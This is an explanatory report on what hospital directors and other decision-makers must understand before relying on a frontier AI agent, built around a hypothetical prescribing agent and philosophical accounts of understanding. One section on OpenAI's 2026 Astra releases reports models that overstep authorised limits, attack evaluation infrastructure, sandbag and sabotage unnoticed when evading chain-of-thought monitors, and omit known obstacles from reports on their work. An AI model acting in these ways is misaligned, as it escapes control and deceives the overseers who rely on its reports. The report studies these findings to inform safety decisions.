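# What Decision-Makers Must Understand About an AI System Before Relying on It in High-Stakes Settings

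## The decision to rely on an AI system, and who makes it

Hospitals, banks, power companies and government departments can now give work to AI systems that run on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In some of that work, an error can kill a patient or ruin a household, and the same error can repeat across hundreds of cases before anyone notices. Someone has to decide whether to rely on the system, and must answer for that decision if it goes wrong. Safety engineers, philosophers and AI researchers have studied what that person needs to understand before relying on the system, but they have not settled the question.

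Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, assert as a starting point that nobody can make a well-justified decision to deploy a frontier model, or to refuse to, without sufficient understanding. This is not obvious, since most people take medicines whose workings they could not describe, and few of them are being reckless. Understanding here means a grasp of a subject that lets a person reason about it, explain it, make predictions and act. This goes beyond reciting facts, though philosophers disagree about what more it involves.

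### A medical director's desk

A hypothetical hospital discharges 200 patients a week. For each patient, a junior doctor compares the drugs taken before admission with those the ward started or stopped, checks the doses, and writes a prescription to take home. A supplier offers the hospital an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in several steps using tools, in this case the hospital's record system. The agent would read the patient's record and draft the prescription, and a doctor would sign it. The agent runs on a frontier model from a different company. The hospital's medical director has to decide whether to allow this.

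At two hundred discharges a week, a serious error in one draft in a hundred means two such drafts a week, and one in a thousand means about ten a year. The signing doctors will catch some of them, but how many depends on how carefully they read after a long run of good drafts. Unlike a tired doctor, the agent may also repeat the same error across many patients. If it misreads one hospital's notation for a weekly drug and drafts a daily dose, it may do so for every patient on that drug.

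Four things land on the director's desk: a system card, a set of benchmark scores, the supplier's written assurance and a safety case.

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI describes the card for its GPT-5.6 models as a detailed report of its work to understand and reduce their safety risks before deployment. Such a card covers the model in general and may contain little about its use in hospitals. OpenAI's card for its later model GPT-6 Astra has about three pages on health and nearly thirty on whether people can monitor the model's reasoning.

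Benchmark scores measure how a model did on a fixed set of test tasks under a fixed marking scheme. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, included results on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. OpenAI revised those results on 22 September because it had misconfigured the evaluations. A director who printed the card at launch would have had incorrect health figures for nineteen days, and nothing on the page would have shown the error. OpenAI also warns that it built its main safety benchmarks from deliberately difficult conversations, and that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The director therefore cannot use those rates to determine how often the agent will get a discharge dose wrong.

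The supplier's assurance is a letter stating that the agent is accurate and that the supplier has tested it. That may well be true, and the letter gives the director someone to blame, and perhaps to sue, but the director still can't tell from it when the agent will fail.

A safety case goes further by making a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, uses a nearly identical definition of "assurance case", a wider term that also covers properties such as security. In a safety case, claims state what is supposed to be true, evidence consists of material such as test results and records, and arguments explain why the evidence supports the claims. For the hospital, the top claim might be that the agent's drafts are safe enough for adult medical wards, provided that a doctor signs each one.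 Narrower claims would support it, for instance that the agent always reads the current drug list and that signing doctors catch most wrong doses. A trial of 500 drafts might serve as evidence for the second of these, and the argument would have to explain why doctors would check drafts as carefully at the end of a working week as they did in the trial.

A defeater is a reason that would undermine a claim in a safety case if it were left unanswered. For example, the supplier may have run its trial on an earlier version of the model. A good safety case lists its defeaters, with an answer to each or an acknowledgment that it remains unanswered.

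Another difficulty is that frontier developers do not currently give customers a safety case for the model itself that they could include in their own safety cases, as Barrett and colleagues report. The supplier can argue in detail about the record system, the wards and the signing doctors, but for claims about the model it has to rely on the system card, whose writers did not have discharge prescriptions in mind.

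### Why the makers cannot simply look inside

With older software, the director could have asked someone to read the rules. A conventional prescribing program might contain a line that halves a dose when kidney function falls below some value, and a pharmacist could find that line and object to it.

A frontier model contains no such line. It is a neural network, in effect a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers do not choose those numbers. They start with more or less random values and run a training procedure that repeatedly compares the network's output with a target and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have done better. The resulting values work, but nobody wrote down why, and each number contributes a little to so many outputs that it has no meaning a person could look up.

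The developer's engineers can inspect every number in the model and still be unable to say why it wrote 5 milligrams and not 2.5. This is called opacity, which means that people cannot follow a system's workings well enough to say why it does what it does. The hospital also faces secrecy, because the developer usually keeps the numbers to itself, but publishing them would not remove the opacity. Researchers have made some progress in working backwards from the numbers to an explanation, and a developer can learn a great deal by testing the model from the outside. Still, a decision-maker cannot settle a doubt about the agent by asking an engineer to check the code.

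### Four decisions about one system

Before a patient goes home with a prescription that the agent drafted, people in at least four positions have decided whether to rely on the agent, and they need to understand different things about it.

The model's developer decides whether to release it, to whom, and with what safeguards. The developer's executives have to consider every user, including hostile ones, so they need to understand the worst the model can do and how well the safeguards hold, but they don't know the wards of a particular hospital where it might be used.

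The medical director decides whether the hospital adopts the agent. For that decision, the model's ability to break into computers matters less than how well the agent fits the hospital: which patients and records it will handle, who checks its drafts, and what happens when it stops working. The director must also repeatedly decide whether to keep using the agent, because the underlying model may change.

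A ward doctor decides whether to sign one draft for one patient. The doctor needs to understand why the dose is right or wrong for that patient, and can often find out from the patient's notes without understanding neural networks.

A regulator or an auditor decides whether to accept the argument that the arrangement is safe. To do this, they need to understand where the argument is weak and what would invalidate it, although the auditor may never see the agent at work.

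In this report, "decision-maker" means a person accountable for releasing, adopting or continuing to use an AI system, which includes the developer's executive and the medical director. The distinction matters because people in the four positions rely on one another. The director's safety case depends on the ward doctor catching errors. The ward doctor may read less closely because the director has approved the agent, and the director may have approved it partly because the developer released the model. Each of them can treat another's sign-off as evidence, even though the other person was answering a different question.

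### Two release decisions at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI made two decisions of the developer's kind in the autumn of 2026, and it published an unusual amount about one of them.

The first concerned GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards the company must have in place. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached that level. A model is at the "Critical" level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal.

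The evidence for this classification includes Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host machine.

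OpenAI also had results on its safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran a further test in response to an incident in which its agents, during an evaluation, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient based on these results. It released Astra on 3 September and initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers.

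On the day it released Astra, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model's chain of thought was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. A chain of thought is the reasoning a frontier model writes out before it answers, and OpenAI monitors this text for signs of trouble. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests with this instruction.

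The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also examined Astra before its public release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unauthorised attack on a simulated software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs it continued after being told explicitly that unlisted targets were out of bounds. AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and cautioned that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. Still, AISI's test showed Astra overstepping more than its predecessor, while OpenAI's own test showed it overstepping less. Both results can be correct, since the tasks differed. Someone who had seen only one result would predict the other poorly, probably without realising it.

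The director might overlook that the release decision can also interrupt the hospital's work. OpenAI warns in *Path to Astra* that its new monitoring may sometimes halt legitimate work, including work with no apparent connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the action and continue. When another company's software calls the model directly, as the supplier's agent would, the task stops. Somebody at the hospital has to know this in advance, because the agent could stop partway through drafting a prescription.

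OpenAI's second decision went the other way. In late September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor model it had planned to release in October. Most of what is publicly known about this comes from a Wall Street Journal report that quoted Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it told users about its work. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal report did not identify. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model gave up less easily on hard tasks, so OpenAI faced a trade-off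 between persistence and restraint.

Later news makes the standard harder to interpret. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. It had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In the system card, quoted in thezvi's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI states that GPT-6.2 performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". That sounds close to one of the faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. The two decisions may be consistent if GPT-6.1 was much worse or if OpenAI gave more weight to its overstepping. The medical director would want to know which explanation applies, because an agent at the hospital could fail to open a patient's kidney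 results and draft the prescription anyway, without mentioning it.

### The question

OpenAI's posts on GPT-6 Astra report many of its findings, but neither *Path to Astra* nor the *Safety overview* names a person who approved the release or records what that person understood of the findings. This is normal. Bloomfield observes that safety engineers ordinarily document claims, arguments and evidence, and leave implicit what anyone involved has understood. He thinks this neglects the original purpose of a safety case, which was to demonstrate and communicate understanding. Generalising a principle from British nuclear regulation, he holds that human decision-makers should understand the risks well enough to make valid decisions and accept responsibility for them.

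Bloomfield gives two reasons why the matter has become urgent. Organisations now build and assess critical systems faster, which leaves less time for scrutiny. AI tools also increasingly write the documentation, so coherent documentation is no longer evidence that a person has thought it through.

Suppose the medical director's file is complete. The system card is the corrected version, the benchmark scores are high, and the safety case includes an answer to each defeater it lists. The director has read all of it and is ready to sign. A colleague asks which patients the agent is most likely to get wrong, why the 500 trial drafts are evidence of how it will perform next winter, and what would make the director switch it off. Possibly neither the director nor the supplier's representative can answer, even though every document is in order. The question is whether signing could be justified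 in those circumstances, and what the director would have to understand for it to be justified.

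## What understanding adds to knowing facts

Suppose the medical director has memorised the supplier's trial report, and the report is accurate. The agent drafted 500 prescriptions and got the dose wrong in six. In all six cases, the patient's kidney function had worsened during their stay, and the agent had used the kidney result from the day of admission instead of the latest one. A pharmacist then asks whether the agent would get the dose wrong for a blood thinner that doctors dose by body weight, if the patient arrived swollen with fluid and lost ten kilos on the ward. The report contains nothing about weight, and the director can't answer.

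Someone who understood the six errors could at least reasonably guess that if the agent takes the first kidney result in the record, it may take the first weight as well. The guess might be wrong, because the software could handle weights differently, but the hospital would know what to check before anyone signs.

The director is like a student described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, who memorises facts from a textbook and so knows a lot but understands very little. It is much harder to imagine someone who understands a lot but knows almost nothing. So understanding seems to require knowing facts and something more. Philosophers disagree about what else it requires, and their disagreement affects what a hospital should expect of its director.

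### One draft or the whole arrangement

Understanding-why means understanding why one particular thing is so, for instance why the agent wrote 5 milligrams for one patient when 2.5 was correct. Objectual understanding means understanding a whole subject or system and how its parts relate to each other. Here the system would include the agent, the record system it reads from, the wards and the doctors who sign.

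A ward doctor can often manage with understanding-why, since the doctor has only one draft and one patient to consider. The director's decision covers future patients, so it seems to require objectual understanding. Most of the philosophical arguments still use small cases of understanding-why, probably because readers can judge them quickly.

### Knowing what depends on what

The philosopher of science Peter Lipton held the simplest view, that understanding something just means knowing more about it, specifically its causes. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, agrees that understanding is knowledge, but thinks a person has to hold that knowledge in a special way.

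Grimm imagines that all the gauges in his 1991 Volkswagen have gone dead and that a mechanic blames a bad ignition switch. He now has an excellent reason to believe that the switch is the cause, but still has no idea how a bad switch could do that. Being told more facts of this kind would not necessarily help. A student can accept every step of a proof on the teacher's word, including which step is the key one, and still not see why the theorem follows.

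The car owner and the student lack grasp, which Grimm explains using an idea from the philosopher James Woodward. Someone who grasps how one thing depends on another can say what would have happened if things had been different, and can anticipate how one variable will change when another does. They can often change the outcome too. A director who grasps why the six doses were wrong can ask the supplier to make the agent sort results by date, or can keep patients with changing kidney function out of the scheme until it does.

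Grimm thinks understanding is a richer kind of knowledge, so he resists the conclusion that it is a skill and not knowledge at all. He uses an example from arithmetic. One person accepts that two and two make four because a reliable authority said so, while another sees that it must be so. Both of them know it, but the second has a richer kind of belief.

### Understanding reached by luck

If understanding is a kind of knowledge, then luck that prevents knowledge should also prevent understanding. A person who happens to read the right time off a stopped clock has a true belief and a decent reason for it, but most philosophers say that the person doesn't know the time. They call such examples Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who made them famous.

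Jonathan Kvanvig argues that this kind of luck does not prevent understanding. In his example, a reader learns from a history book why the Comanches dominated the southern plains. The book is accurate, but most of the others within reach are full of errors, and the reader could easily have picked up one of those. Kvanvig denies that the reader knows why the Comanches dominated, but he thinks the reader understands why, because the reader's beliefs are true and the reader sees how they explain one another.

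Linda Zagzebski goes further and holds that "it is impossible to understand without understanding that one understands". On her account, the conditions for understanding lie within the person's own awareness, so an accident in how the beliefs arose would not undermine it. She even allows that some understanding does not require true beliefs. Grimm disagrees, and gives the example of someone who finds a refrigerator warm, notices that it is unplugged, and concludes that this is why it stopped working. In fact a short circuit broke the refrigerator, and somebody unplugged it afterwards for fear of fire. The person feels sure of understanding the fault but does not understand it. Grimm seems right about machines. If so, a director who feels sure of understanding an AI system may still not understand it.

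Grimm replies to Kvanvig that the Comanche example does not distinguish two kinds of bad luck. In one version, the book's author made up an explanation that happened to be true. The author does not understand why the Comanches dominated, so it is hard to see how a reader could gain that understanding from the book. In the other version, the book is sound, but the reader could easily have picked up an inaccurate one. Grimm compares this to a case from John Hawthorne, in which six children each look up the capital of Austria in a different book and only one of the books is right. People tend to say that the child who read "Vienna" knows the answer. If that child knows, then so does the reader of the sound Comanche book, and the example no longer shows understanding without knowledge.

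Duncan Pritchard's view falls between these two. He imagines a homeowner who asks why the house burned down. If the homeowner asks a man in a fire officer's costume, who guesses faulty wiring and happens to be right, the homeowner neither knows nor understands why. If the homeowner asks a real officer standing among costumed impostors, Pritchard thinks the homeowner understands why but does not know, because the homeowner could easily have asked an impostor. He also thinks a small child whose parent blames the wiring knows why the house burned down but does not understand why, because the child has no idea how wiring starts a fire.

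The worthless-source version could easily arise at the hospital. Suppose the supplier's engineer never looked at the agent's logs and wrote the explanation about kidney results just to fill a box on a form, but it happened to be correct. The director reads it, reasons well from it, and answers the pharmacist's question about weight. Kvanvig would credit the director with understanding, while Grimm and Pritchard would not. Their disagreement makes no difference to the patients for these six errors. But the same engineer will explain the next fault just as confidently, and probably wrongly, and the director will have no reason to treat that explanation differently. Grimm and Pritchard's view is therefore better for someone who has to keep making decisions.

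### Hills's abilities, and what testimony can pass on

Alison Hills puts the weight on what a person can do. She holds that someone who understands why a thing is so has the link between the thing and its reason under control, and shows this through a set of abilities. Take the fact that a draft dose was too high, and the reason that the agent used an old kidney result. A director who understands why the dose was too high can:

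- follow someone else's explanation of the error;
- explain the error in the director's own words;
- conclude, on hearing that the agent used an old result for a patient whose kidneys have since worsened, that the dose will be too high;
- draw the matching conclusion in a similar case, such as an old weight;
- give the right reason, on hearing that the dose was too high;
- give the right reason for a similar error elsewhere.

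The pharmacist's question tests the fourth of these abilities. A director who has only memorised the report can perhaps manage the first, and can manage the fifth for the six patients the report covers, but can do little else.

Hills developed much of this for ethics. Dishaw (2024) notes in *The Object of Moral Understanding* that most recent work treats moral understanding as a kind of understanding-why. Someone can learn from a trustworthy friend that an act is wrong and why it is wrong. Hills argues that this knowledge does not give the listener the abilities on the list. Telling someone how to serve a tennis ball does not make them able to serve, and she thinks grasping a reason is similar. If she is right, the director can gain a great deal of knowledge from an afternoon with the supplier's engineer but little or no understanding.

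A good reply to this begins with an anonymous reviewer's objection, which Grimm reports in a footnote. The reviewer argued that the Volkswagen's owner does understand something after talking to the mechanic: that the gauges would have worked if the switch had been sound. The owner can then answer one what-if question, so the owner and the mechanic would differ only in how much they understand. Grimm is sympathetic, and suspects that anyone who really accepts that one thing happened because of another, rather than just repeating the words, must already have a little of the ability in question. The Comanche dispute also counts against a strict view of testimony, since Kvanvig and Grimm both assume that a reader can come to understand history from a sound textbook.

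How much someone understands after being told a fact depends on what they already know. If someone tells the hospital's pharmacist that the agent uses the first result in the record, she may see at once which drugs are at risk, because she already knows which doses depend on which measurements and was missing only that fact. A director who last prescribed ten years ago will understand less from the same sentence. Hills could accept this, because the pharmacist already had the relevant abilities. Hills's argument still counts against treating a briefing as proof of understanding. Whether the director may rely on the pharmacist's understanding instead is a separate question about deference to experts.

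### Degrees of understanding, and a threshold that moves

So far the question has been whether or not a person understands. Baumberger (2019), in *Explicating Objectual Understanding*, thinks philosophers would disagree less if they took seriously that understanding comes in degrees, which nearly all of them accept. He defines objectual understanding as understanding a subject by means of a theory, using "theory" broadly to include models, diagrams and works of history. The director's theory would be a working picture of which entries the agent on the wards reads, which patients that endangers, and which errors the doctors catch.

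On Baumberger's definition, a person understands a subject by means of a theory only if the person is sufficiently committed to the theory. Given that commitment, the person understands the subject to the degree that:

1. the person grasps the theory, which means being able to use it;
2. the theory answers to the facts;
3. the person's commitment to the theory is justified.

Baumberger uses "commitment" to mean accepting a theory for a purpose, such as making predictions. This does not require believing that every part of the theory is literally true, so scientists can be committed to idealised models. Stronger commitment does not bring better understanding, so a director does not understand a system better by being more enthusiastic about it.

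Grasp comes in degrees. A person with a weak grasp of a theory can follow someone else's use of it and restate it in different words. A person with a good grasp can apply the theory to new cases, estimate roughly what would change if part of the system were different, and judge where the theory stops being reliable. Baumberger compares two climate scientists who use the same model equally correctly. One can anticipate how the results would shift if a component changed, while the other has to run the model to find out, so the first understands the climate better. Justification also comes in degrees. A scientist who can check how well the model fits the data understands more than one who has to take colleagues' word for it. Luck reduces understanding but doesn't eliminate it, which makes the argument over the Comanches somewhat less important.

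Baumberger holds that context determines how well someone must understand something before we can say outright that they understand it. His examples concern purposes. Closeness to the facts matters more than ease of use for reliable projections of regional climate, while the reverse is true in many classrooms. He does not discuss deaths or injuries, but his point extends naturally to such stakes.

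Suppose the director first allows the agent to draft only for short-stay surgical patients on a few ordinary drugs, about twenty a week, with a pharmacist checking every draft. A rough understanding of the agent may be enough, because the pharmacist would probably notice a pattern of errors before it harmed many people, and the director can stop the trial at any time. Now suppose the director extends the scheme to all 200 weekly discharges, including patients on drugs that become toxic when kidneys fail, with a tired doctor's signature as the only check. The same understanding is no longer enough. If the hospital applied one fixed standard to both, it would have to either forbid the small trial or allow the full scheme.

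If the threshold can move, a hospital that is short of junior doctors will be tempted to set it at whatever level its director already meets. Baumberger offers no procedure that would prevent this. He thinks that weighing the conditions calls for informal judgement, and he leaves open whether strength in one may make up for weakness in another. That seems harmless in a classroom, but in prescribing, a director who reasons very fluently from a false picture of the agent will send doctors to check the wrong patients. It would be safer to require a minimum on each condition separately.

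### Páez on one output and the whole model

Páez (2019) applies these ideas to opaque AI models in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. Researchers in explainable AI try to make such models and their outputs understandable. Páez argues that they lack a clear goal until they know what it means for a person to understand a model.

Páez's argument starts with a man who knows why the earth is warming because he has often heard on television that greenhouse gases are the cause. But he cannot say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa in 1883. To answer, he would need some understanding of how the atmosphere works as a whole. Following later work by Grimm, Páez concludes that understanding-why is objectual understanding on a small scale. It follows that nobody can understand why an AI model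 gave a particular output without some understanding of the model itself.

Páez therefore sees little value in methods that show only which inputs go with which outputs. With such a method, a user can change a patient's age and watch the dose change. He thinks the user learns only loose generalisations and cannot tell whether they will hold for patients unlike those in past data. People also cannot settle who is to blame for a harmful output if they know only the model's past accuracy. He prefers simplified stand-in models that imitate the original, provided their users know where the imitation fails. These stand-ins are not strictly true of the original, but he defends them with Catherine Elgin's idea that a model can be "true enough" for a purpose.

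The climate example is persuasive, but Páez is less persuasive when he dismisses experiments on inputs and outputs. Earlier in the paper, he calls tinkering with a system an obvious source of causal knowledge, and he treats the ability to steer a system into new states as a sign of understanding. A hospital could give the agent fifty invented patients who differ only in the dates of their kidney results. If the agent used the earliest result every time, the hospital would have learned something about how the agent works without examining the inside of its neural network. Páez could fairly answer that the finding covers only the cases tried and might no longer hold after a model update.

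It is also unclear what counts as the "whole." The agent consists of a frontier model and some ordinary software, and the fault may lie in the software. Perhaps the tool that fetches results lists the oldest first, and the model takes the one at the top. A programmer can read that tool's code line by line. The director would then have reason to expect the same trouble with weights, and would know where to look, even though the network remained as opaque as before. So Páez seems right that the director needs an account that covers more than the single draft, although it may not have to explain the inner workings of the model.

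### Understanding as a set of measurable abilities

Four years after Páez's paper, Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, reported that it was still unclear how to evaluate methods for explaining AI, or even how to use the field's terms. Páez was one of the group, and so was Timo Speith. The following year, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, proposed a way forward. They do not try to define understanding once and for all. They describe a person's understanding of an AI system by what the person can do with regard to it, and they sort the relevant abilities into six clusters:

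- recognizing what an output means;
- assessing whether an output, or some other aspect of the system, is inadequate;
- predicting what the system will do;
- intervening on the system or its inputs to bring about a result;
- explaining how an output came about or how the system works;
- designing such a system, down to its parts and how they fit together.

The clusters are ordered from easy to hard, with intervening and explaining at the same level. The order is approximate, because someone may be able to explain a system's output without the expertise to judge whether it was appropriate.

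Speith and colleagues use the example of a system that ranks job applicants. A rejected applicant who wonders whether they were discriminated against needs to assess one decision. An auditor has to assess the system's overall behaviour and predict whether it will stay fair, and a developer who wants to repair an unfair system has to know how to intervene. Speith and colleagues criticise the proposal for the EU's AI Act for requiring "sufficient understanding" without reflecting these differences. At the hospital, the ward doctor has to assess the agent's drafts. The director should be able to predict which patients the agent will get wrong, and to intervene by narrowing its use or stopping it. Nobody at the hospital needs to be able to design the agent.

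Researchers can measure most of these abilities and have already measured some. In one study, participants worked out what a simple model would output for new cases. In another, participants had to find which value to change to get a different result. Designing is so hard that Speith and colleagues know of no study that has tested it.

One objection to Speith and colleagues is that a person may understand something but be unable to show it, for example because they lack the words. Speith and colleagues reply that the abilities are what people need in practice. Another objection is that a person may parrot an explanation or guess correctly. Speith and colleagues answer that this is not real explaining or predicting, and that a careful tester can expose it by asking for a restatement or for predictions across a range of what-if cases. Maya Krishnan has argued that researchers should drop the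 idea of understanding and aim directly at fairness or safety. Speith and colleagues think the abilities are still worth naming, since the same few come up whether the goal is fairness or safety.

They also warn that whoever supplies the explanation may have their own interests, and may be able to make the listener feel they understand without giving them any corresponding ability. This warning applies to the hospital because its supplier is selling something. Asking the director "do you feel you understand the agent?" would not reveal the problem.

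The proposal is the most practical of those discussed here, but it does not address the argument about luck. If the engineer made up an explanation that happened to be true, a director who learned it would still pass every one of these tests. The tests measure only what the director can do today, so somebody also has to ask where the explanation came from.

### What counts as failure

The accounts give different verdicts on directors who would look much alike in a meeting.

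| The director | Does the director understand? |
|---|---|
| has memorised a true report and cannot go beyond it | No, for Kvanvig, Pritchard, Hills and Grimm. Baumberger could allow a trace at most. |
| answers new questions well, using an explanation that the supplier made up and that happens to be true | Yes, for Kvanvig. Hills allows some understanding by luck. No, for Pritchard and Grimm. Less than otherwise, for Baumberger. |
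| answers new questions well, using one sound report from a pile of bad ones | Yes, for Kvanvig and Pritchard. Usually yes for Grimm, but not if the director had been believing the bad ones too. |
| can follow and restate the pharmacist's explanation but cannot apply it to a new patient | Minimally, for Baumberger. Hills and Grimm would want more. |
| explains the six errors fluently and has the cause wrong | No, for Kvanvig, Pritchard, Hills and Grimm. Poorly at best, for Baumberger. |

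Zagzebski's account differs from the others on the last row of the table because it relies on inner transparency, which makes it hard to say what the fluent director is missing. Páez would add a failure that the table leaves out, in which a director can explain one draft but has no understanding of the system that produced it.

These philosophers agree most clearly about the first row. They all want the person to see how the facts bear on one another, and most look for evidence of this in cases the person has not met before. A longer report would not have solved the director's problem, because if it had covered weight, the pharmacist could have asked instead about a patient whose drug list changed on the morning of discharge.

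## Understanding through simplifications that are not strictly true

The medical director now explains the six wrong doses by saying that the agent works from the results taken on admission. The pharmacist can use this rule to work out which patients to worry about, but it is not strictly true. The agent runs on a neural network that contains no such instruction, and it will do something else with some records.

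Nobody can hold a complete account of a frontier model in their head, so a decision-maker's understanding of one will rest on simplifications like this. A person who reasons from a false picture may not understand anything, like the person who blamed the unplugged cable for the warm refrigerator. But Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, argues that people often understand a thing better through a picture that is false in places, drawing mostly on evidence from science.

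### Accepting something without believing it

Bloomfield quotes Elgin's definition of understanding from *True Enough*. To understand a topic is to be committed to a comprehensive, connected body of information about it. That information must be based on fact, change in response to reasons or evidence, and enable the person to draw nontrivial inferences, argue, and perhaps act.

Elgin uses "commitment" to mean acceptance, which for her, as for Baumberger, does not require belief. In *Replies*, Elgin (2020) explains that accepting a claim means being willing and able to use it in reasoning or action when trying to find something out. The director can accept that the agent works from admission results, and plan the week's checks on that basis, while knowing there are exceptions.

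To accept a claim, a person must also be willing to rely on it. *Elgin on understanding* (Gordon, 2019) describes Stella, a creationist professor who teaches evolution superbly but thinks it is false. Gordon suggests that Stella may still understand evolution. Elgin replies that Stella understands the theory, much as a literary scholar understands *Paradise Lost*, but does not understand how the diversity of life came about. A director could understand the supplier's safety case in the same way, explaining how each claim supports the next without relying on any of them to decide what happens on the wards.

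### Felicitous falsehoods

A felicitous falsehood is a simplification that is not literally true but is true enough to reveal what matters. One of Elgin's main examples is the ideal gas law:

pV = nRT

Here p is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its temperature and R a constant. The law describes a gas whose molecules do not attract each other. Real molecules do, and physicists have a more accurate equation that allows for this:

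pV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + …

N is the number of molecules and k is another constant. The values of B, C and D depend on the forces between the molecules. If a fixed amount of gas spreads through a large volume, every term after the 1 becomes almost zero, leaving the ideal gas law in different notation. If someone compresses the gas hard, those terms grow and the ideal gas law gives the wrong pressure.

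Physicists keep the simple gas law even though they have a more accurate equation. Elgin's explanation is that people reasonably assume any term in an equation matters, so a term that makes no difference distracts them from the relation between pressure, volume and temperature. The philosopher Michael Strevens holds that such inaccuracies do no harm because they concern factors that don't affect the result. Elgin thinks they also help people understand. For example, when a drop is about to break away from a tap, physicists can treat the water as a vertical line and ignore gravity. They then see that many different liquids have the same shape at the breaking point. Someone who fully calculated the drops of each liquid could easily miss this.

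The director is worse off than the physicist, who can use the long equation to calculate the short one's error at a given pressure. Nobody has an equivalent of the long equation for a frontier model, although interpretability researchers are working on parts of one. The director can find the limits of a simplification only by testing it, and can't know before then whether it is felicitous.

### Samples and what they are samples of

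A swatch of cloth in a furniture shop has the sofa's colour and texture and also stands for them. Elgin calls this exemplification. A sample highlights some of its own features, such as colour, and leaves out others, such as size. Elgin thinks models work in the same way. Textbook diagrams usually show the earth's orbit as a long ellipse, although its two axes are almost equal. A reader can correctly learn from such a diagram that the orbit is an ellipse, but would get its shape badly wrong by also copying the diagram's proportions.

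Bloomfield uses this idea to explain tethering, which means basing an account on evidence that bears on the matter at hand. Test results and incidents tether an account only if they have the feature they are supposed to show. The 500 trial drafts are a sample of the agent's work on the patients the supplier chose, with the model version it was running then. If few of those patients had failing kidneys, the drafts are a poor sample of how the agent handles such patients, no matter how many drafts there are.

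Good reasoning achieves little without tethering. Elgin observes that people can correctly infer, from what they know about pigs and aerodynamics, that pigs could fly if they had wings, but this inference doesn't improve their understanding of pigs or flight.

### Fitting the pieces together and revising them

The claims in an account should also support one another. For example, a ward doctor may remember an odd dose, an engineer may suspect that the results tool lists the oldest entry first, and a log may contain an old date. Each is weak evidence alone, but each is what one would expect if the others were right, so together they make a decent case. Elgin uses the term "reflective equilibrium" for the state people reach by adjusting their claims until they support one another. In that state, each claim is reasonable in light of the others, and the whole account is at least as reasonable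 as any available alternative.

That last condition may be too easy to meet for frontier models, because all the available accounts of a model may be poor. Elgin agrees that there should be some minimum. She doubts that the oracle at Delphi could have given anyone an understanding of the future, even if it had predicted much better than rival oracles. But she does not say what that minimum is, so a hospital would have to set it by considering what a wrong prediction would do to patients.

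Equilibrium is also provisional. Suppose the pharmacist goes back through the 500 drafts and finds eight patients whose kidneys had worsened enough to change a dose. The agent got six of them wrong, as the supplier reported, and two right. In both of the correct drafts, the agent had used a new kidney result that a doctor had typed into the notes. It would be better for the director to revise the rule than to dismiss these two as luck. The new rule would be that the agent works from admission results unless somebody has written a newer one in the notes. The hospital would then know more about how the agent reads a record. Elgin values mistakes because a person who examines one properly can learn something about the subject in this way.

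### One rule and two decisions

The director may still prefer the cruder rule that the agent always works from admission results, because it is easier to remember. Whether the rule is safe to use depends on the decision.

The director first uses the rule to choose which drafts the pharmacist should check, and sends her the drafts for every patient whose kidney function has worsened. At the rate in the trial, that is about three patients a week. For roughly one in four, the agent will have used the right result, and the pharmacist will have wasted a few minutes.

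Next, the supplier offers to automate the correction by having the software halve the drafted dose whenever a patient's kidney function has fallen below a cut-off since admission. This would correct the error every time only if the crude rule were strictly true. When the newer result was in the notes, the agent has already halved the dose, and the software halves it again. A patient on a blood thinner could then go home on half the dose they need, at greater risk of a stroke. If the trial's proportions held, the software would wrongly halve about forty doses a year, though eight patients are too few to give a reliable rate.

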